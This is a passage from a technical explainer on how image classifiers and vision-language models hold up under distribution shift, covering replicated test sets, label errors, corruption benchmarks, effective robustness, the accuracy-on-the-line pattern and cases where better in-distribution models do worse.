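The choice of images changed accuracy by 14 points, as much as the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and its equivalents. The difficulty of the matched set remained puzzling, because its average selection frequency was slightly higher than the original images' 0.71, so it should have been no harder.

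### Selection bias in the replication

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, attributed most of the accuracy drop on the newly collected test set to the small number of workers who judged each image. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of the share of people who would select an image. The errors in these estimates average out to zero over all images, but not over the images that end up in the test set.

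Suppose that 90% of people would select a clear picture and 60% would select a doubtful one. The chance that exactly 8 out of 10 workers select a picture is then 19% if it is clear and 12% if it is doubtful. Suppose also that 80% of ImageNet's pictures are clear, because its creators had already filtered them, but only 30% of the Flickr pool is. By Bayes' rule, a picture that 8 out of 10 workers selected has an 86% chance of being clear if it came from ImageNet and a 41% chance if it came from Flickr. Its expected true selection frequency is 86% in the first case and 72% in the second, although the measured frequency is 80% in both. Matching the two sources on measured frequency therefore makes the new test set harder.

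Recht and colleagues calculated average selection frequencies from the same measurements they had used to choose the images, which hid the fact that workers selected ImageNetV2 images less often than the original ImageNet images. Engstrom and colleagues collected new measurements from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas the earlier measurements had put ImageNetV2 two points ahead. After correcting statistically for the bias, they estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point accuracy loss remained unexplained.

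The other eight points are still real errors on correctly labelled photographs, but they no longer support the claim that classifiers lose 12 points on a fresh sample of equally clear images. Such images may also be easier for people than for networks. In a small CIFAR-10 experiment by Recht and colleagues, people were about equally accurate on the old and new images that were hardest for the networks.

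### Unusual photographs and artworks

Three other test sets from the same period contain images that differ from ImageNet's on purpose.

**ObjectNet** controls for viewpoint and background. Paid workers photographed household objects in their own homes, against specified backgrounds and from specified angles, so a chair might lie on its side on a bed. Reported accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. Some of this loss arose because many of the photographs show several objects but have only one label, so a classifier that names a different object gets no credit. Ali Borji later recovered part of the loss by cropping the photographs to the labelled object.

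**ImageNet-A** contains 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, which its creators collected from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, a nature-observation site. They kept a picture only if ResNet-50 networks misclassified it and gave the correct class a probability below 15% (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*). People classify about 90% of the pictures correctly. Because the selection guarantees that ResNet-50 fails, its score can't be used to estimate how often it fails in ordinary use. DenseNet-121's score of only about 2% is more informative, because it shows that a network of a different design fails on the same photographs.

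**ImageNet-R** contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ResNet-50 scored about 92% on ordinary photographs of these classes and 36% on the renditions. The renditions look very different from the photographs, and ImageNet-R's creators chose to count a painted dog as a dog, although ImageNet's instructions had told workers to avoid drawings and paintings.

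### Wrong and missing labels

Label errors affect accuracy on the standard test set as well as on shifted ones. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled the validation images for 625 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, leaving out most of the wild animals that only experts can tell apart. Annotators listed every ImageNet class they could see in each of the 31,250 images. They found more than one valid class in 37.9% of the images and none in 4.3%. The original label was invalid for 13.8% of the images, including those with no valid class.

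Kisel and colleagues then scored 13 models again, accepting any valid label. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, rose from 76.4% to 82.4%. EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, stayed at about 90%. The gap between them shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7 without any change in either model. (Every model got credit for the images with no valid class. Without those images, the new scores would be 81.6% and 89.6%.)

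EVA-02 gained nothing because it had learned the patterns in ImageNet's labels, including the mistakes. On images whose only valid label differs from the original, it was right 26.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for GPT-4o. Where the original label was the only valid one, EVA-02 was right 96.4% of the time and GPT-4o 86.1%. This complicates older measurements of robustness, because a classifier whose ordinary score includes credit for reproducing labelling mistakes will lose that credit on a new test set with different mistakes, even if it recognises the objects equally well.

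Measured accuracy also depends on how researchers collect a model's answers. A general-purpose model answers in text and may name something that is not on the list of classes. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, scored 43.4% on the original labels when Kisel and colleagues gave it the full list and counted every off-list answer as wrong. It scored 52.7% when they replaced each off-list answer with the nearest class name, and 62.0% when they gave it no list and matched its free description to a class. The new labels are also open to revision. When annotators rechecked difficult images on which GPT-4o's answer had differed from theirs, they adopted its answer or added it to their own in about half of the cases.

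### Corruptions that web-trained models have not seen

A corruption benchmark tests how a network handles unfamiliar damage only if the network's training images didn't contain similar damage. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a collection of hundreds of millions of captioned web images, and easily found pictures with the kinds of noise, blur, weather and compression used in ImageNet-C. A network trained on such data may do well on ImageNet-C because it generalises well or because it has seen many similar images, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

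They therefore designed six distortions that are very unlikely to occur on the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with an unrelated picture of similar average colour.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, bent strokes.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with circles, squares and stars.
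- **Stickers** covers it with small patches of other photographs.
- **Luminance checkerboard** makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.

Each LAION-C distortion has five levels, like ImageNet-C's corruptions. Li and colleagues applied the distortions to ImageNet photographs grouped into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, and removed pictures that could belong to two classes. This produced about 131,000 test images. In a comparison of image features, LAION-C was considerably further from the LAION images (a distance of about 70) than ImageNet-C was (about 40).

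The researchers tested 58 vision models and 19 students. Each student sat in a darkened room and classified 600 pictures, with small bonuses available for accuracy. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, so random guessing would score 6.25%. The table gives average accuracy over the five levels.

| Distortion | Best model | Best person | Average person | ResNet-50 |
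|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% | 28.0% |
| Glitched | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% | 20.8% |
| Vertical lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% | 18.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% | 7.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% | 23.4% |

On LAION-C, the best single model, from the EVA family, averaged 67.5% accuracy over all six distortions. The best people averaged 55.2%, but this figure combines results from several people because each student saw only two of the distortions. GPT-4o averaged 54.1%, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, and ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet, 19.9%. The best models roughly matched the best people on three distortions and easily beat them on the other three. A few years earlier, people did far better than every model on tests of this kind.

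Low scores could also mean that the distortions had removed the information needed to classify the images. To check this, Li and colleagues trained one large network further on more than 336,000 images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics, from 51% to 94% on vertical lines, from 70% to 97% on glitched images and from 88% to 98% on checkerboards. So most of these images still contained enough information, and much of the original difficulty came from the network's unfamiliarity with the distortions. (The paper's tables give conflicting starting scores for geometric shapes and stickers.) But even after the extra training, the network classified only 14% of the images with the strongest stickers correctly.

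The human comparison needs some care. At the strongest level, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models succeed by using scraps of background. That is an advantage in this test, but it is the same habit that makes a classifier mistake a cow on sand for a camel. The models' mistakes also differ from people's. The researchers measured the overlap with Cohen's kappa,

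κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is how often a model and a person are both right or both wrong on the same picture, and p_e is how often that would happen by chance. For example, if the person is right 60% of the time and the model 70%, chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%. If they actually agree 72% of the time, κ is 0.39. Most models scored between 0.15 and 0.45 on a scale where 1 means identical mistakes. A person checking a model's work can't assume that the pictures the model gets wrong will look difficult.

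### Vision-language models in 2026

Much recent work tests vision-language models, which take an image together with text. Most of these tests consist of questions about pictures, so the results are not directly comparable with ImageNet scores.

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) applied 49 kinds of alteration, in 133 settings, to the images in two sets of multiple-choice questions. They tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. On MMBench, the set that depends more on the images, the nine models in the main comparison scored between 85% and 91% with clean images. Most mild alterations lowered their accuracy by a percentage point or less. But for each model, at least one setting lowered accuracy by between 26 and 34 points. The largest drops came from enlarging the image by resampling and from stretching parts of it.

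Accuracy losses corresponded poorly to how bad an image looked to a person. Strong darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while the mildest frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. Turning the image upside down lowered it by 10.3 points, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 graded corruptions caused at their highest severity. Saxena and colleagues hypothesise that the models cope with changes of colour and noise but depend on the fine spatial arrangement of the image, which they process in small patches.

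They also tested the models with no image at all, a check that ImageNet tests never needed. Without the images, accuracy fell by an average of 47 points on MMBench but only 12 on MMMU-Pro, where the models could often get the answer from the text or by guessing. Corrupting an image has little effect on an answer that barely depends on it, so a small loss on such a test is weak evidence of robust vision. One model even did slightly better on average with altered images than with clean ones.

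Irrelevant information can also reduce accuracy, even when images are clear. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) added true but irrelevant information to 506 images without changing the correct answers. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 69.2%, and the newer GPT-5's from 81.6% to 78.1%. Models trained to reason at length lost more accuracy than the models they were built from. The two kinds had been about equally robust to ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise, which suggests that distraction is a separate weakness.

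Jia and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models on ImageNet-A and on images of objects with misleading words attached, such as a cat labelled "dog". Some of the models were based on CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Other researchers had trained these versions further to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes in pixel values meant to cause errors. These "robust" versions averaged 34% on ImageNet-A and 32% on the misleading labels. Ordinary CLIP did better on both, although its accuracy on ImageNet itself was comparable. SigLIP2, a newer family trained on captions, did best overall. CLIP scored 38% on a separate set of animal pictures, but Jia and colleagues had generated these with an image model, using prompts that a search procedure had selected for causing errors. Like ImageNet-A, these pictures show that failures exist but not how common they are.

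The strongest models of late 2026 make few mistakes on simple visual questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts. More than half of the prompts include an image, with tasks such as counting mugs or reading a sign. The prompts come in groups of four close variants, so the exam also tests robustness to small natural changes. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. On the first version of each prompt, individual people scored 90.8%.

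Kelly and colleagues also counted how often a model was right on all 16 attempts at a group, four for each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4% of the groups. Its overall error rate was 2.2%, so if its errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 70%. Its errors were therefore concentrated on a few prompts that it repeatedly got wrong. On the groups that mainly test vision, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon 77.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 62.4%.

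These figures overstate how often the models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Most often, the models misjudged a position or direction or miscounted objects. Visual prompts were the easiest kind for people but the hardest for the models. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant and had little trouble with the other three. Longer reasoning did not help much with vision. When Gemini 4 Carbon, another Google model, switched from low to high reasoning effort, its score for getting all 16 attempts right rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

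## How is robustness measured apart from ordinary accuracy?

A model's accuracy on shifted data often follows its ordinary accuracy very closely, so researchers measure robustness separately by comparing the model's accuracy on shifted data with that expected of a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy. By this measure, most methods meant to make ImageNet classifiers robust have helped little against natural shifts. However, the relation between the two accuracies does not hold on some datasets, and an overall trend can hide a large group of examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse.

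### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models. One scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, while the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model loses 14 points under the shift and the first loses only 5, but ranking them by shifted accuracy would favour the second, mainly because it is more accurate on the standard test set.

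Their solution is a baseline, B, fitted to standard models, which are models trained on the usual data with no special attempt at robustness. B(a) is the shifted accuracy to expect from a standard model whose ordinary accuracy is a. The effective robustness of a model f is its shifted accuracy minus that expectation:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − B(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. Suppose standard models with 80% ordinary accuracy typically score 64% on the shifted data, and those with 90% typically score 76%. A model with 80% ordinary accuracy that scores 75% on the shifted data has an effective robustness of 75 − 64 = 11 points, and a model with 90% that scores 76% has 76 − 76 = 0.

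Relative robustness measures what an intervention did to a particular model. If f′ is the model f after the intervention, then

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

If robust training had turned the 90% model into the 80% model, τ would be 75 − 76 = −1 point. The training would have added 11 points of effective robustness but made the classifier slightly worse on the shifted data and much worse on ordinary data. Taori and colleagues therefore ask that a useful intervention raise both effective robustness and τ.

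ImageNetV2's images are somewhat harder than the originals because of how researchers selected them. Effective robustness also accounts for this difference, because harder images lower the baseline as well as the models' accuracy. The added difficulty therefore doesn't by itself make one model look more robust than another.

### The study of 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings, which produced about a billion predictions. The settings included seven natural shifts and many corruptions and adversarial attacks. They fitted the baseline to 78 standard models. Most of the other models had either training meant to make them robust or far more training data.

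On newly collected images, the standard models' accuracy rose almost linearly with their ImageNet accuracy once the researchers had rescaled both. The share of variation that the line explained, r², was 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames. The baseline for ImageNet-A needed two separate lines because the dataset's creators had kept only images that ResNet-50 got wrong. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while among more accurate models, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A.

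Robustness to synthetic shifts poorly predicted robustness on ImageNetV2. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Some individual corruptions, such as blur and brightness, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than the average over corruptions did, but training on them produced little of that robustness.

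More training data helped a little. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5, and one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection gained 1.1. That last network's accuracy dropped 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. But another network trained on the same collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

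Effective robustness and relative robustness differed most clearly in tests on videos. For each frame, the researchers counted the classifier's worst answer among the neighbouring frames, which look almost the same to a person. On one of these tests, adversarially trained models, which are trained on images altered to fool them, had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. They lost less accuracy than ordinary models between the original frame and the worst neighbour, but their original accuracy was so much lower that ordinary models still did better on the worst frames.

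These disappointing results do not hold for every natural shift. On the paintings and sculptures of ImageNet-R, one adversarially trained model gained 22.7 points of effective robustness and 5.7 points of relative robustness. Some models trained on extra data gained up to 29.1 points of effective robustness.

The same correction is useful when comparing models of different sizes. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers under gradually stronger shifts, found that larger models lost less accuracy. In one family of models, however, the partial correlation between size and accuracy under shift, controlling for ordinary accuracy, was −0.36. The larger models did better because they were more accurate in general, and their size gave no additional benefit. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) makes the same adjustment when comparing language models on several shifted datasets,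 because otherwise the results would mostly show which models were better overall.

### Models trained on different data

A single baseline test set is fair only if all the models were trained on similar data. Suppose an ImageNet model scores 75% on ImageNet and 50% on a test set of captioned web photographs, while a web-trained model scores 60% and 70% on the same two sets. Both score 55% on a third dataset. The model with the lower baseline accuracy looks more robust, which is the web-trained model if the baseline is ImageNet and the ImageNet model if the baseline is the web photographs.

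*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. Each group appeared more robust when the in-distribution test set came from the other group's training data. A web-trained model's high robustness score may therefore partly reflect the choice of ImageNet as the standard in-distribution test set.

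CLIP's advantage over the ImageNet baseline does not come simply from having more images. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on between half and one thirty-second of ImageNet's images per class, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) also rules out training set size as the cause of CLIP's effective robustness. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for language models. The choice of pretraining data determined how a model's loss on one dataset related to its loss on another, while model size and even large differences in architecture had limited effect.

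### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same regularity well beyond ImageNet. They trained more than 3,000 models, tested each on in-distribution and OOD data, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. The models ranged from modern neural networks to much older methods, such as nearest neighbours, which gives an input the label of the most similar training examples.

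Ordinary accuracy is an awkward scale for a straight line. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to ImageNetV2 gives a perfect classifier only 90.8% and any classifier below 18% a negative accuracy. Miller and colleagues therefore used the probit scale, Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2, and the values have no upper or lower limit. (Taori and colleagues used the logit scale, which is very similar.) A line then has the form

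Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = slope × Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + offset

With a slope of 0.8 and an offset of −0.32, ordinary accuracies of 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% correspond to shifted accuracies of 64%, 76%, 84% and 94%. The shifted accuracies of 64% and 76% are the baselines for the two models above.

The fits were remarkably close:

| Training data | Shifted data | R² on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Newly collected images (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
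| CIFAR-10 | Images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras at new locations | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras at new locations | 0.536 |

Changing a model's settings, training it longer or giving it more examples from the same distribution moved it along the line but not off it. The bounds in *A theory of learning from different domains* limit how far error can rise after a shift but allow any pattern within that limit, so they don't predict that models would stay on the line.

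Networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images were more accurate than networks trained from scratch but stayed on the same line. Those fine-tuned on the wildlife images followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new camera positions in the wildlife images, whereas the satellite images are all taken from directly overhead. Without fine-tuning, ImageNet networks classifying CIFAR-10 images still lost accuracy on the new test set, but less than the line predicted.

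A model can also gain effective robustness while becoming less accurate on both ordinary and shifted data. Replacing half of a ten-class model's answers with random guesses would lower its ordinary accuracy from 95% to 52.5% and its shifted accuracy from 84% to 47%. The baseline shifted accuracy for a model with 52.5% ordinary accuracy is about 39%, so the guessing produces nearly 8 points of effective robustness, but the model's relative robustness is −37 points.

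### A Gaussian explanation

Why should such different models fall on one line? Miller and colleagues offer a simple case in which they must. There are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and an input x is a list of d numbers. Within each class, x follows a normal distribution with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy is

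acc₁ = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖))

because y(θ·x) is normally distributed with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, and the answer is right whenever this quantity is positive.

Now let the shift change the mean to αμ + bΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and change the standard deviation to γσ. Substituting these into the formula gives

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + (b/γσ) × (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The last term depends on the classifier, but it is tiny because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is no larger than (b/γσ)√(2 ln(2/δ)/d). For example, if d = 100,000, α = 0.7, b = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1, a classifier with 90% ordinary accuracy has a predicted shifted accuracy of 81.5%, and with 99% probability the prediction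 is off by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Real images are not like this, and the model gives a line with no offset. The model is still useful because it suggests when the line should fail. If an adversary chooses Δ after seeing θ, the last term need not be small. If pretraining data contain information about Δ, the classifier can learn to resist the shift. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, adding equal noise in all directions can bend the line.

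Miller and colleagues tested the last prediction by adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.44 with ordinary Gaussian noise and 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images.

The worst exception they found was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for recognising tumours. Its OOD images come from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Stronger augmentation of the training images reduced it but did not eliminate it.

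### When better models do worse

A downward slope would be worse than a widely scattered plot, because the model with the best ordinary accuracy would then be a bad choice for shifted data. This can happen when the models with better ordinary accuracy get their scores by relying on a spurious correlation, such as the one between cows and grass.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that OOD accuracy on Camelyon17 can fall as in-distribution accuracy rises. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained the last layer of each with ten new seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 ordinary models. They also trained 24,000 last layers with a method that penalises reliance on the same features. The inverse relationship appeared for most of the ten original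 networks, at least over part of the range. It was faint in the ordinary models, whose in-distribution accuracies were all similar, and obvious in those trained with the penalty.

Earlier researchers could easily have missed the inverse correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary models after ten passes through the training data, with all the original networks on one graph, the points formed a vertical band and the downward slopes were no longer visible. They also found inverse correlations of varying strength on four of five other datasets, using ordinary networks and common training methods. On the Waterbirds images, the version of a network with the best in-distribution accuracy often didn't have the best OOD accuracy.

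These experiments show that the trend can reverse on real data, but not how often it does, which Teney and colleagues say is difficult to estimate. The trade-off on Camelyon17 also isn't fixed, since methods that build in more knowledge of the task have exceeded both the highest in-distribution accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in Teney and colleagues' experiments.

Mislabelled training data can also reverse the trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. They coloured the digits so that colour was partly linked to the label, flipped some labels at random, and trained every network until it fitted all the training labels, including the wrong ones. In-distribution and OOD accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were.

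The researchers then trained more than 400 networks on satellite images whose labels were linked to geographic region. With a label noise rate of 0.5, the correlation was negative among networks that had memorised all the training labels. Without label noise it was positive, so the spurious correlation between labels and region was not enough on its own to reverse it. It was weaker but still positive when training stopped before the networks had memorised all the labels.

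The likely mechanism is that the features which really indicate the class can't explain a wrong label. To fit it, the model must give weight to nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. These weights may do little harm on familiar data, but a shift in the nuisance features can add up to a large change in the model's score. For a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues proved that the shift flips a correct positive answer with probability at least

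1 − exp(−k(ag − C/k)² / (2s²M²))

provided that C is at most kag. Here k is the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, a and M are the smallest and largest sizes of their weights, C is the highest score the classifier gives, g is how far the shift moves the features on average in the harmful direction, and s is the spread of the shift. Let a = M = 0.1, g = 0.5, s = 1 and C = 2. With 50 nuisance features, the shift lowers the score by 2.5 on average, and the guaranteed error is 22%. With 100, it lowers the score by 5, and the guaranteed error is 99%.

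In simulations with 20% of labels wrong, larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because they contained more wrong labels for models to memorise. However, the satellite experiment used far more label noise than most real datasets contain. Models' accuracy on ImageNetV2 is still almost linearly related to their accuracy on ImageNet, despite the invalid labels that Kisel and colleagues found.

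### A positive average with a negative part

There is a further possibility, that the line is real for the whole test set but not for large parts of it. Consider three models tested on 1,000 OOD images:

| In-distribution accuracy | Correct on group of 750 | Correct on the other 250 | Correct on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 540 (72%) | 130 (52%) | 670 (67%) |
| 85% | 525 (70%) | 175 (70%) | 700 (70%) |
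| 90% | 510 (68%) | 220 (88%) | 730 (73%) |

As in-distribution accuracy rises, total accuracy rises, even though accuracy falls on three quarters of the images. The large improvement on the remaining quarter outweighs the small decline on the rest.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a procedure called OODSelect to find such groups. It works as follows:

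1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same in-distribution data, and measure the in-distribution accuracy of each.
2. Record which OOD examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Choose a group size, S, and look for the S examples on which accuracy correlates most negatively with in-distribution accuracy. There are too many combinations to check, so the procedure gives each example an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. It changes the weights gradually to lower the correlation, with a penalty if their sum departs from S.
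4. Use 60% of the models to select the examples, 20% to tune the procedure and the remaining 20% to measure the final correlation.
5. Repeat for other values of S, and find the largest group with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

One of their tasks was to tell whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. The 1,800 models were trained on four collections of X-rays, and the OOD data were 71,433 images from a fifth. The correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy was 0.86 across all the OOD images, but −0.60 on a selected group of 55,000 (77%). The paper's full table of results gives −0.46 for a group of this size, with a standard error of 0.14. The correlation was about −0.8 for a selected group of 50,000 images and close to zero for one of 60,000.

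### Does the selection create the result?

A procedure that searches for a negative correlation might find one that is due to chance. Salaudeen and colleagues guard against this mainly by taking the final measurement on models that played no part in selecting the examples. The correlation was weaker but still negative when the two sets of models also came from different families of network. A correlation caused by coincidental errors in particular models would not have persisted in the others.

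Group size is not the explanation either. On 55,000 X-rays chosen at random, the correlation was 0.84, almost the same as for the full set. Difficulty is another candidate, so the researchers also took the examples that the most models had misclassified. For 55,000 X-rays this again gave 0.84. The other datasets are less uniform:

| OOD data | Group selected | Correlation, all data | Correlation, selected group | Same, using ranks | Correlation, hardest examples |
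|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 of 71,433 | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 25,000 of 52,823 | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Tumour images, hospital 4 | 35,000 of 129,838 | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| Tumour images, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Wildlife (Terra Incognita) | 1,500 of 6,122 | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
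| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 800 of 2,656 | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 250 of 3,929 | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The evidence is strongest for the online comments, where the correlation for the selected examples is very different from that for either control. For the wildlife and everyday objects, the hardest examples gave nearly as negative a correlation as the selected ones, and the differences are within the standard errors, so difficulty may explain much of the result. The rank correlations use only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate them. Salaudeen and colleagues report that their conclusions are the same with ranks, but the correlation becomes positive for hospital 5 and the sketches.

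Wrong labels in the test data could produce the same pattern. In a task with two classes, a model that recognises the true condition is marked wrong on a mislabelled X-ray, so better models would score lower on mislabelled images. Among the 7,500 X-rays that models most often misclassified, the correlation was −0.44, so wrong labels may have had some effect. However, vision-language models that did better on the in-distribution X-rays also did better on the selected ones, with a correlation of 0.94, which is evidence against wrong labels as the main cause.

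The controls tested new models on the same images. They show that models trained on the same data share a weakness on these X-rays, but not that the weakness would appear in the same proportion of another hospital's patients. It is unclear what the selected images have in common. The reported differences from the full set in patients' sex and race, and in how often certain conditions appeared, were modest. For instance, 68% of the selected images had a particular category of pleural finding, compared with 61% of the full set. Most of the other datasets had no such information.

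A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the loss. In the table of three models above, the correlation within the larger group is −1, but the best model overall scores only four points lower in that group than the worst model overall. In *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". Those percentages are the approximate sizes of the selected groups, not the share of examples on which the best model did badly.

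Still, the results undermine the common inference that, because downward slopes are scarce, spurious correlations rarely do harm in practice. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) argues that many popular benchmarks don't contain the harmful kind of shift. In an earlier version of the OODSelect paper, Salaudeen and colleagues said that the positive trend is often a result of mixing different kinds of example. In the published version they say only that it "can be", which fits their evidence better.

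### What an in-distribution score can forecast

A developer can predict a model's accuracy on shifted data from its in-distribution accuracy if earlier models have already established the line relating the two. Suppose earlier models, tested on labelled data from the shift, follow a line with a slope of 0.8 and an offset of −0.32 on probit-scaled axes. A new model with the same training data that scores 95% in-distribution should then score about 84% on the shifted data. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for shifts such as ImageNet to ImageNetV2, such predictions are accurate within one percentage point for models trained by ordinary ERM.

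Without labelled data from that shift, the developer doesn't know the slope or offset of the line (attempts to estimate accuracy from unlabelled data are a separate subject). The linear trend often holds across a range of similar shifts, so the developer may reasonably expect a model with higher in-distribution accuracy to do better again, but can't predict by how much. Even that expectation is unsafe on a dataset like Camelyon17, where a model with 95% in-distribution accuracy could be almost as accurate at the new hospital or no better than random guessing.

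The forecast also applies only to average accuracy over the whole shifted dataset, so a hospital choosing between two X-ray models can't infer from their ordinary scores which one is better for patients with a particular condition. Teney and colleagues recommend testing candidate models on several distributions throughout development, because a developer who discards every model with a lower in-distribution score will never find out whether one of them was more robust.

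## What do rare individual outliers in the training data do to a classifier?

A rare training example with a correct label can help a classifier handle similar cases later, while a mislabelled example can cause errors. The two often look alike during training, so methods that remove one tend to remove the other. Fitting unusual examples improves accuracy on standard benchmarks. The evidence under distribution shift is mixed, because a network can fit an unusual example without learning anything that applies to other inputs.

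### Mislabelled examples and rare ones

Suppose a set of animal photographs contains one albino deer, correctly labelled "deer", and one ordinary dog mislabelled "deer". Networks usually train on the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the assigned label. If p = 0.05 for both pictures, both have a loss of 3.0. Nobody can tell from the loss alone whether p is low because the label is wrong or because the picture is unlike anything else in the training data. Late in training, the network may fit both pictures, which brings both losses near zero. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) confirmed in experiments that difficulty and label noise both raise the loss and lower the network's confidence, so filtering by loss or confidence also discards useful examples.

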